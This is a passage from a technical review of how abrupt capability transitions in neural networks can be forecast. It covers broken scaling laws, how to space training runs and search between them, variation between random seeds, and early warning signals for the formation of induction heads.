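If $p$ and $q$ are equal, a model of half the size reaches the break after twice as many steps. A developer could then approach the break by training a small model for longer. But the formula also allows breaks that depend on only one dimension. If a task needs some minimum model size, extra training will not get a smaller model past the break.

The test case was sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the right answer depends on whether four particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The network has to learn which four bits matter, out of 91,390 possible sets. Three of them predict the answer no better than none, because the fourth can always flip it. Training therefore shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps.

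Caballero and colleagues trained simple networks of different widths on this task, with more than 100 seeds per point. The formula extrapolated accurately, in one experiment to scales ten times larger in more than one dimension at once. They also repeated the noise-free simulation. As with addition, extrapolation past a break worked only if the fitted points came close enough to it, but they don't give a number for how close. When they varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900, a small number was enough, and the position of the points mattered more than their number.

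### How broken laws do on larger models

Caballero and colleagues reported in 2022 that their formula extrapolated better than each of four simpler formulas on 69% of 72 image-classification curves and 75% of 20 language curves. They also fitted GPT-3 results at seven sizes and predicted the result at the eighth. This worked on some tasks, but they write that on many others, results vary so much between seeds that a forecast would need considerably more than seven points.

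Later comparisons are less favorable to the broken law. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, tried the same five formulas on 192 curves from large language models. The broken law had the largest typical error, about 10%, compared with 4% for the best of the others. But it was the most accurate on curves where performance gets worse before it improves, which the simpler formulas cannot describe.

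Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared a law with one break to a simpler, two-constant power law for $-\log$ accuracy. They fitted both to language models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Each law was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, and the average error was 2.0 percentage points for the simple law and 2.5 for the broken one. However, they fitted the simple law only to models that scored at least five points above chance. It therefore describes how an ability grows once it is visible but doesn't cover the earlier flat stretch, where a developer would look for a warning.

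A neural network can predict accuracy without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one trained on the accuracy records of public models. Its predictions on 66 tasks had an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss. Whether such a network can predict a jump still depends on whether its training records contain similar ones.

A loss curve can also extrapolate well without predicting an ability that depends on the loss. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict the results of a robot's actions. The prediction error followed a smooth law well beyond the range of the fit, but only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² FLOPs, could solve simulated object-handling tasks.

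### How far apart to space the runs

If formulas need points near the transition, a developer who doesn't know where it is has to space the runs closely enough to hit it. Suppose a transition has a width of 2, so that success rises from 10% to 90% while compute doubles, and suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale. If each run uses $r$ times the compute of the one before, the chance that a run lands inside the transition is

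$$\frac{\log 2}{\log r}$$

for any spacing $r$ of 2 or more. The table adds a narrower and a wider transition, along with the cost of the ladder.

| Compute ratio between neighboring runs | Width 1.5 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Cost of the whole ladder (top run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 (the top of the GPT-3 family) | 16% | 27% | 53% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 18% | 30% | 60% | 1.11 |
| 6 | 23% | 39% | 77% | 1.20 |
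| 4 | 29% | 50% | 100% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

Factors of 2, 4 and 6 are also the intervals at which some AI companies' policies have called for new tests.

Small runs use so little compute that a long ladder with spacing $r$ takes only $r/(r-1)$ times the compute of its top run. Reducing the spacing from 10 to 4 raises the total by a fifth and raises the chance that a run lands in a transition spanning a factor of 2 from 30% to 50%. Reducing it from 4 to 2 raises the total by another half, mostly because it adds a run at half the compute of the top one.

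A single run inside the transition shows that intermediate success rates exist, but not how wide the transition is. To guarantee three runs inside a transition that spans a factor of 2, the developer would need to space the runs by a factor of 1.26, and the whole ladder would use 4.8 times as much compute as its top run.

### What it costs to search

A developer uses less compute by spacing the runs widely at first and then searching the gap where the change occurred. Suppose a model with 1 unit of compute fails a task and a model with 10 units passes. The developer then trains a model at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 3.16 units. If it passes, the transition lies between 1 and 3.16 units, and if it fails, between 3.16 and 10. Each further run halves the remaining gap on that scale.

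| Result of the first run | Second run | Third run | Total cost of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 3.16 | 1.78 (pass) | 1.33 | 6.3 |
| Pass at 3.16 | 1.78 (fail) | 2.37 | 7.3 |
| Fail at 3.16 | 5.62 (pass) | 4.22 | 13.0 |
| Fail at 3.16 | 5.62 (fail) | 7.50 | 16.3 |

If the results have no noise, three runs narrow the tenfold gap to a factor of 1.33. Together they use between 6 and 16 times as much compute as the run at the bottom of the gap, and 10.7 times as much on average. The run at the top uses 10 times as much, so the search takes about as much compute as training the large model a second time. Training models at all seven intermediate scales would take 26 times as much as the bottom run, though a developer with enough hardware could train them at the same time.

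Halving works only if the large model already exists. A developer who wants to find the transition while scaling up can start at the bottom of the tenfold range, increase compute by a factor of 1.33 with each run, and stop at the first success. If the transition lies within the range, this takes between 1.3 and 36 units of compute, or 14 on average. The average is about a third more than the three halving runs use, but this method doesn't require the large model, and it never trains a model with more than 1.33 times the compute at the transition.

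Variation between seeds makes both searches less reliable, and halving cannot correct an early mistake. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, all three are right only 73% of the time. A gap of 1.33 is also narrower than a transition of width 2, so the last runs will often score between 10% and 90%. Fitting a curve to the success rates is then better than recording each run as a pass or a fail.

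### A step, a steep curve or a break

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion. Testing only two or three sizes gives little information about the shape of the curve between them. If the lower score is 9%, all the curves in the next table pass through both points.

| Shape of the curve | Size at which success reaches 50% | Predicted score at 48 billion parameters |
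|---|---|---|
| A sudden step | Anywhere from 13 to 175 billion | 9% or 80% |
| A sigmoid (S-shaped) curve | 66 billion | 39% |
| A power law for −log success, without a break | 50 billion | 48% |
| Flat up to a sharp break at 100 billion | 125 billion | 9% |

Testing one more model, with 48 billion parameters, would rule out some of these curves. A score of 9% would exclude the sigmoid and the unbroken power law, but a step at 60 billion and a break at 100 billion would both still fit. A score of 45% would exclude a single step, but the two smooth curves would be hard to tell apart because they differ by less than ten points at that size, and another seed might shift the score by as much. No series of runs can distinguish a true step from a sigmoid that completes its rise between two neighboring runs.

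Even without a jump, a change in one fitted constant can offset a change in another. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports fitting a single power law to language-model loss. The exponent was about 0.048 when the final floor was kept low and 0.074 when it was allowed to be high. Adding a second power-law term removed this ambiguity but introduced two more constants.

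Statisticians have standard tools for deciding whether a series of points contains a break. Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at whichever point gives the smallest error. A change-point test then checks whether the two lines fit better than one by more than noise would explain. Two joined lines have four constants: a height, two slopes and the meeting point. At least two model sizes must lie beyond the break to determine both the meeting point and the second slope, but GPT-3 has only one.

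The test also has to account for the search over meeting points. Someone who tries five meeting points and accepts a break if any passes at the 5% level may find false breaks in up to 25% of smooth curves. The usual remedy is to simulate many noisy curves without a break, run the same search on each, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

Caballero and colleagues suggest another way to choose the number of breaks. They hold out the largest few points in the fitting set, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that predicts the held-out points best. This is a sensible check against overfitting, but it fails if the only evidence of a break is in the held-out points, because none of the curves were fitted to those points.

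Testing more tasks for jumps produces more false jumps. If all 210 BIG-bench tasks that Wei's co-authors sorted had improved smoothly, a test at the 5% level would still have flagged about ten as jumps. A developer can divide the 5% by the number of tasks (the Bonferroni correction), which keeps the chance of even one false jump at or below 5%. With 210 tasks, each then has to pass at about the 0.02% level, and a ladder of eight model sizes will seldom provide evidence that strong.

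Retraining the models with new seeds and retesting only the flagged tasks may be more practical. If the two rounds are independent, an average of about 0.5 false jumps would remain. New seeds matter because all the tasks share the same models, so one lucky run can produce jumps on many tasks at once. Wei et al. did not estimate how many of their 67 emergent tasks showed false jumps.

### Forecasts with intervals

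A single fitted curve doesn't show how many others would fit nearly as well. Bayesian methods weight these alternatives by plausibility and give a range for the next result. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with breaks and some with temporary declines in performance. Given the first points of a real curve, the transformer returns a probability distribution for the later ones. Its typical error on the 192 language-model curves was 2.7%, lower than any fitted formula's.

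Lee and colleagues point out that when a model's early curve is flat, the model may have reached its limit or may be about to improve sharply. A prediction interval should be wide enough to include both outcomes.

But their method leaves out future breaks in a curve that is already improving. When the visible part of an artificial curve ended on an improving segment, no further break followed. They chose this deliberately, reasoning that almost anything could happen after an unseen break and that allowing for it would make the predictions uselessly vague. Their intervals therefore apply only if the current trend continues. If there is a one-in-five chance that a new break will push the result outside the interval, a nominal 90% interval will contain the result only about 72% of the time. A developer has to estimate that chance separately, and the curve provides little evidence about it.

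### Letting the results choose the next run

If a method estimates how uncertain its predictions are, developers can use those estimates to choose which model to train next. Lee and colleagues started with four points on each curve and repeatedly added the point where the prediction was least certain. Their predictions improved as they added points and were better overall than those of the other Bayesian methods they tested. The halving search follows the same principle. If the change is a step that is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, the developer is least sure whether a model at the midpoint will pass.

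In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also considered cost. Their method starts with a batch of the cheapest runs and fits the scaling law from many starting values, because different sets of constants often fit the early data equally well. It then picks the run expected to most reduce uncertainty about the large models relative to its cost, and refits the law after each result.

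They tested it by replaying existing experiments, mostly on language models, with 65 scaling laws across eight tasks. They scored forecasts by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The method used 10% of the compute needed for all the runs on six of the tasks, and 50% on the other two. Its average $R^2$ was 0.79, against 0.71 for a fit to all the runs and 0.32 for a fit to the half that needed the least compute. More data can make a forecast worse if most of it comes from small models that follow a different trend.

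Li and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable when an abrupt transition does not appear in the early runs and the chosen formula cannot represent one. The method selects runs for which the plausible curves give different predictions. If every curve under consideration is smooth, none predicts a jump, and the method has no basis for selecting runs to look for one.

Another approach is to start many runs and abandon the less promising ones early. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, gave small language models of different sizes an equal initial budget, then repeatedly gave more compute to the best and stopped the rest. The basic version favors small models, which improve fastest at first, so they added a predictor of each model's future loss. They obtained accurate scaling laws with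 up to 98.7% less compute than training every model in full. In a search for an ability that appears late in training, the same rule might stop a run shortly before the ability emerged.

Choosing runs well is also hard for AI agents. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agent systems 30 forecasting problems built from past training runs, chosen because a standard power law did poorly on them. When the agents were given all the small-scale results, their median $R^2$ was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose runs and spend compute on each, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The agents tended to choose runs that used little compute, and curves that agree on those runs can differ widely at larger scales.

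Meng and colleagues also tried choosing runs by simple fixed rules. With 2% of the full budget, choosing the smallest runs in every model family gave a median $R^2$ of −1.46, much worse than guessing the average. Spreading the choices from the smallest to the largest run in each family raised it to about zero, still no better than that guess. The improvement came entirely from covering a wider range of scales.

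One agent's failure shows how a search for a capability transition could go wrong, though none of these experiments was designed to find one. On a set of image models, the agent did eight runs in each of four families to learn the shape of the curve, but only two small runs in each of 14 others. It assumed all the families improved at the same rate and extrapolated up to 1,000 times beyond its largest run. The 14 families with two runs each produced 96% of the total error. A few larger runs in those families would have tested the assumption.

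## Training many seeds at each scale: when one run per size misleads

Scaling plots usually rest on one run per size, mainly because of cost. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training 25 seeds of its open models would cost about $10 million, so the team trained each model once. In experiments with many seeds, the same training recipe has produced some models that master a task and others that fail it completely.

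### Two hundred runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum backwards so that they could carry digits as they went, and every digit came with a hint marking its position. One series of models had six layers and between one and 12 attention heads (components that pick out which earlier tokens to use) per layer, and the other had eight heads per layer and between one and 12 layers. The team trained 200 seeds at each size, which was feasible because a run took at most about six hours on one chip.

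At the smallest sizes, every run failed. At many of the larger sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one group of runs near zero and another scoring high. The most common score stayed near zero up to a certain size and then jumped. Over the same sizes, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

The successful group appeared abruptly, at two heads per layer in one series and at three layers in the other, and was clearly separate from the failures from the start. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes as the minimum capacity for learning the task. Most runs at these sizes still failed, so a developer with one run per size would probably place the transition too high. Below the minimum, success may be very rare rather than impossible, since 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 1.8%.

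On a second task, models learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to count through 60. Average performance over 250 seeds first fell and then rose as the networks got wider, because the share of runs that succeeded fell and then rose. The successful runs themselves improved steadily with width. A scaling curve can therefore dip because models are less likely to learn the task, even if those that do learn it keep getting better.

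### One run at each of five sizes

Suppose a training run has a 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 probability of producing a model that solves the task at five successive model sizes, each trained with twice the compute of the one before. A developer who trains one model at each size will see one of the following patterns.

| Results from smallest to largest | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fail, pass, pass, pass, pass | 8.5% |
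| Fail, fail, pass, pass, pass | 19.8% |
| Fail, fail, fail, pass, pass | 19.8% |
| Fail, fail, fail, fail, pass | 8.5% |
| All five pass or all five fail | 1.9% |
| Some model fails although a smaller one passed | 41.4% |

With one run per size, results show a single clean step 57% of the time, and the step can fall between any two neighboring sizes. Two labs that each saw a clean step would disagree on its location 71% of the time. Each would report that the ability appeared within one doubling of compute, although the success probability rises from 10% to 90% over a 16-fold increase in compute.

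Extra seeds don't reveal a gradual change in the success rate if the developer plots only the most common result at each size. With three runs per size, this plot shows a clean step 74% of the time. With hundreds of runs, it almost always does, because the majority result switches from failure to success where the probability of success crosses one half. The developer has to plot the share of successful runs to see the gradual change.

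### Whether the scoring creates the two groups

An all-or-nothing score could split the runs into two groups by itself, even if they differed only slightly in the underlying skill. If the pass mark lay in the middle of their range, about half would score near zero and the rest near 100%. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models with a continuous measure. For each sum they took the loss on the digit that the model predicted worst, then averaged over all sums. They used the worst digit because errors were so rare that averaging over the whole answer would have hidden them. The runs still fell into two groups on this measure.

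This answers part of the objection by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that all-or-nothing scoring turns smooth improvement into a jump. Scoring can't explain why two runs of the same size differ so much in the loss itself. But average accuracy over many seeds rose more gradually than the most common score, which partly supports their view that improvement is smooth. Results from single runs can jump from one size to the next even when the average over all possible runs changes gradually.

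### Eighty versions of Qwen2.5

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each model to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the main experiments, they did this with 80 different random resets per mixture.

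| Model | MMLU questions in the training mixture | Scores across the 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | About 20% and above | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% is failing to give valid answers. The runs therefore split mostly on whether they learned the answer format, and many in the upper group did little better than guessing. The larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the extra training may explain some of the larger model's greater reliability.

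For the smaller model at 10%, Zhao and colleagues also examined the loss on MMLU answers. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, rejected a single peak at p < 0.001. The training losses of the 80 runs did form a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only training loss would have had no obvious sign that the runs had split.

Resetting the top of a model is only a partial substitute for training it again. All 80 runs inherited the same pretrained lower layers, which probably makes them more alike than independent runs. But the reset also damaged the part of the model that produces answers, which may exaggerate the variation in format.

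In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much variation shared training removes. They trained small models that predict text one character at a time, then continued training several copies from the same checkpoint with the remaining data in different orders. Copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less in their next-token predictions than independent runs did. By extrapolation, copies that separated with 10% of training left would disagree about 82% less. The researchers didn't reset any layers in these copies, so the percentages don't apply directly to the Qwen experiment.

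Zhao and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch with 80 random seeds to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct in English, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed.

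### Ten seeds of each Pythia model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary pretraining, using Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. In one task the prompt contained a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. A run counted as successful if its final checkpoint ranked the right token first.

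Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. At around 124 million parameters, most seeds still failed a harder task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence that names two people. Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether models could repeat a word from earlier in the prompt and whether they could continue a numbered list. Larger models learned these sooner on average.

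Each of these results rests on a single prompt, so saying a model "learned the task" overstates the evidence. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several number-copying prompts, they listed only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models as solving all of them. A model could also learn one prompt much earlier in training than another of the same kind.

The halving search took about eight tests to find when each run learned a task, out of 154 checkpoints per run. The search assumes that a model doesn't later lose the ability, and this assumption was checked. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which limits the precision. Runs of the same size with different seeds learned the task at widely different times. Some of the runs that failed might have succeeded with more training.

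Baherwani and colleagues then tested a possible cause. They compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one just before it. They gave one attention head at a time in the earlier model its attention pattern from the later model, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. On the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the earlier copy of the string.

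The test is good evidence that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right information once its attention heads found it. It is less clear that these 16 heads explain the ability in general, because Baherwani and colleagues chose them using the same prompt they then tested them on. Across different copying prompts, the sets of influential heads overlapped on average about five times as much as random sets would, but in one of the seven models the overlap was barely more than random.

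Each head may search for useful patterns separately, which would make a model with more heads more likely to find one early. In experiments on an artificial task related to sparse parity, adding heads did speed up learning. Steering the heads towards the right pattern removed the long period without progress.

An earlier study of the same models found much less variation. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine of the ten seeds at each size for *PolyPythias* and compared the runs on standard benchmarks. Scores were generally consistent, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at 410 million parameters with sudden spikes in their training loss. But the models' answers to individual questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Two runs can get the same average score by answering different questions correctly, so a stable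 benchmark score doesn't show that every run has the same abilities.

### How many seeds are enough

Ten seeds are enough to show that runs differ, but they give a poor estimate of how often a run succeeds. The next table gives exact 95% intervals for the success probability at one size.

| Runs at that size | If half succeed | If none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% to 93% | 0% to 60% |
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 0% to 31% |
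| 20 | 27% to 73% | 0% to 17% |
| 80 | 39% to 61% | 0% to 4.5% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 0% to 1.8% |

Ten successes in ten runs at 160 million parameters are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success probability as low as 69%. If the true probability is 50% at one size and 70% at another, it takes about 93 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

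A developer can do better by fitting one curve to all the sizes. In the five-size example, ten runs per size would locate the 50% point to within a factor of about 1.6 in compute, if success follows an S-shaped curve. With one run per size, the fit often breaks down because the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, which makes the best-fitting curve infinitely steep.

Repeated small runs can also give an early warning. At the smallest of the five sizes, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the ability, while ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once. Those ten runs use 63% of the compute of one run at the largest size. That compute would be wasted if the models were too small to learn the task, which the developer won't know in advance.

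### Whether larger models vary less

Average scores seem to vary less across seeds in larger models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from three seeds of reinforcement learning on programming problems at two model sizes. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion. For pretraining, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that chance alone could change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points at 1.3 billion parameters.

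Among these studies, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated pretraining runs at the largest model size. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, they trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens. The standard deviation between seeds was below one point on most of 13 benchmarks. But these models still scored at chance on standard MMLU, where a single 13-billion-parameter run improved suddenly at about 800 billion tokens. Models that all fail a task will have similar scores, so this experiment doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds at the MMLU transition.

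A stable average can also hide differences between seeds on rare cases. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each Pythia size they studied. Late in training, predictions grew more alike across seeds for the larger models but not for the smallest. On infrequent tokens, the seeds' predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began. An ability that depends on rare material in the training data could therefore vary more between seeds than the overall loss suggests.

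Across several families of models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement on the next token falls slowly with parameter count $N$, in proportion to $N^{-0.08}$ to $N^{-0.20}$. A model with 100 times as many parameters would still show 40% to 69% as much disagreement. These figures measure differences in prediction and don't directly give the chance that one run has an ability and another lacks it.

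Fine-tuning can bring back variation between runs. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) studied BERT-type models, an older design, and found that larger models varied more between fine-tuning runs, even though the large version varied less than the base version between pretraining runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per method to detect the largest effect they had measured, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. These seed counts are rough because they estimated the spread from three runs.

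Runs should stop differing on a given task once models are large enough that nearly all of them learn it. But the largest models are also closest to learning harder tasks, and their runs could differ on those instead. None of these experiments trained many copies of a frontier model on a task that models of that size are just starting to learn, so small variation in average scores is weak evidence that frontier runs all gain the same new abilities.

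### What one large run can show

A developer who trains one large model can still find out what that model can do, because tests of the finished model apply to it whether or not its seed was lucky. Variation between seeds matters when the developer uses the result to predict another run, such as a retrained version or a competitor's model of the same size.

One failed run is weak evidence of how often the same recipe would succeed with other seeds, since it is compatible at the 95% level with any success probability up to 97.5%. Someone who initially considered all success probabilities equally likely should still give the next run a one-in-three chance of success. If a developer retrains a model that didn't show a dangerous capability when tested, the new copy therefore needs its own test, even if the recipe hasn't changed.

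A developer can estimate ordinary score noise from the large run, without any extra training, by measuring how much its scores fluctuate between the last few checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models were mostly the same ones that fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of a single run. But if a run has settled firmly into the failing group, its last checkpoints will all fail, and they won't show that another seed might have succeeded.

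Repeating only the last part of training takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) trained two copies of its open model on different data in a late stage of training and then merged them. A team that already does this could test both copies for dangerous abilities before merging. The branching experiments suggest that agreement between two copies that shared a long stretch of training is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent runs.

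Fine-tuning usually takes even less compute, and testers can repeat it with several seeds when they try to bring out a hidden ability. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, a single attempt will usually miss the ability, but five attempts have an 83% chance of revealing it at least once.

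## Testing many checkpoints of one run: forecasting when induction heads form

Testing checkpoints from one run takes the least compute of any way to test a closely spaced series of models, because it requires no extra training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on that token takes, so testing 100 checkpoints of a model the size of GPT-3 on 10 million tokens each would take about 0.1% of its training compute.

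With checkpoints this close together, researchers can also look for changes inside a model that come before a new ability. The most thorough test so far of such changes as warning signs involves a simple ability, copying from earlier in a text.

### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller model

Most training runs lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end, and models improve as it falls. A checkpoint from halfway through was saved before this happened, so it usually performs worse than a model whose schedule was planned for that amount of training. As a result, a transition may appear later in the checkpoints than it would in such models. A developer can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and training the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, which takes some extra compute.

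All the checkpoints of a run also have the same number of layers and parameters, so they can't show what a larger network would learn, however closely spaced they are. Developers who test checkpoints need to include some from post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant or agent, because it can add abilities or make existing ones easier to bring out.

### Induction heads and the heads that form before them

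An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" comes up again later, the head looks up what followed "Ada" the first time and makes "Lovelace" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each token about the one before it, so that the induction head can search for a token that came after "Ada". Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, a transformer normally needs at least two layers to form one.

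Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly. They measured how much a model benefits from a long context by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. According to Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, they studied 34 models, and this benefit rose abruptly in every model with more than one layer, at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. It went from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4. This means the typical probability of the right token was at most 1.16 times as high late in the context as early on before the change, and about 1.5 times as high afterwards. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

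Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the attention calculation included information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. As Barez and colleagues point out, this is evidence that forming the circuit causes the ability to develop, which removing a head from a finished model could not show. The result also makes previous-token heads a natural place to look for signs that induction heads are about to form.

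The approximate timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in each training batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size makes the change occur after about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Testing a range of model sizes only at the end of training would therefore have missed this transition, because all the models would already have had the ability.

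The training text must also contain enough repetition for copying to improve predictions. When Aoyama and colleagues cut natural text into sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

### Thirty runs that differed only in seed

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict how such runs differ. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with different seeds on an artificial language in which passages recur at varying distances. A run counted as having acquired the ability once it predicted repeated material at least 2 nats better in two consecutive tests. At 2 nats, the right token is typically about 7.4 times as probable as it would be without the repetition.

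The runs reached this level between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the preceding token. In all 30 runs, this happened before the ability appeared. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to when the ability appeared, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. Runs with earlier alarms nearly always acquired the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order).

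A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe gave this rule an advantage by choosing the best loss threshold in hindsight, but its median lead was still only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late, because the loss was responding to the transition itself. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone but concluded that this was a mistake, since a signal can rank runs perfectly and still give no useful warning.

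The jump came at a similar time in all 30 runs, so a forecast that ignored the signal would have done fairly well. Guessing step 6,525 every time would have been off by at most 875 steps. Forecasting the jump 975 steps after the alarm was off by at most 150 steps, about a sixth as much. The small improvement in copying before the jump didn't help predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03).

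### Intervals and blind tests

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 90% forecast interval and the other 15 to check it. The method, split-conformal calibration, measures the forecast errors on the first group and makes the interval wide enough to cover the required share of them. With only 15 runs, a 90% interval must be about as wide as the largest error. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the right answer for all 15 of the other runs, though at the 95% confidence level this is compatible with a true coverage as low as 78%.

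Howe then fixed the alarm threshold and the interval, recorded them publicly, and trained new models with different settings. The first blind test used a wider network and text with less repetition. The second used a new artificial language.

| Test | Runs inside the forecast interval | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 15 of 15 held-out runs | 975 (all 30 runs) | 0 of 15 |
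| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

### Runs built to fail

A false alarm is a warning on a run in which the ability never appears. If every run they study acquires the ability, researchers can't count false alarms, and an alarm that always went off at step 1 would look excellent. Howe therefore trained models that could not acquire it. For the original settings, ten trained on text with no repetition, where copying would not improve their predictions, and five had only one layer.

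Previous-token heads didn't form in the ten two-layer models. The highest scores were between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold of 0.10. Howe had expected the heads to form anyway and set off false alarms. But each token in this language depended only on the token immediately before it. A model could learn that without attention, so previous-token heads were useful only for copying.

Howe then designed a language in which predicting the next token required the previous token as well as the current one, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not the text repeated. The simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had detected a component that copying requires, but the models were using that component for something else.

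The fix was to require two signals in the same test: a high previous-token score and the first small improvement in copying. The improvement in copying wasn't reliable alone either, since it briefly gave a false alarm in two of the ten runs that learned to copy. Together, the two signals produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs in either language. In the harder language, they also ranked the ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

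Howe specified the combined rule before running this test, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been a repair chosen afterwards. Across all the experiments, the appropriate rule for each language gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That result is still compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 11%, and other languages could contain traps that Howe didn't try.

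### A warning at 84% of the way

The 975-step lead depends on how fast the model learns. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the ability grew 2.27-fold. Halving the batch size increased it 2.35-fold. The fixed interval had worked in the first two blind tests because the changes made in those tests happened to leave the speed of learning about the same.

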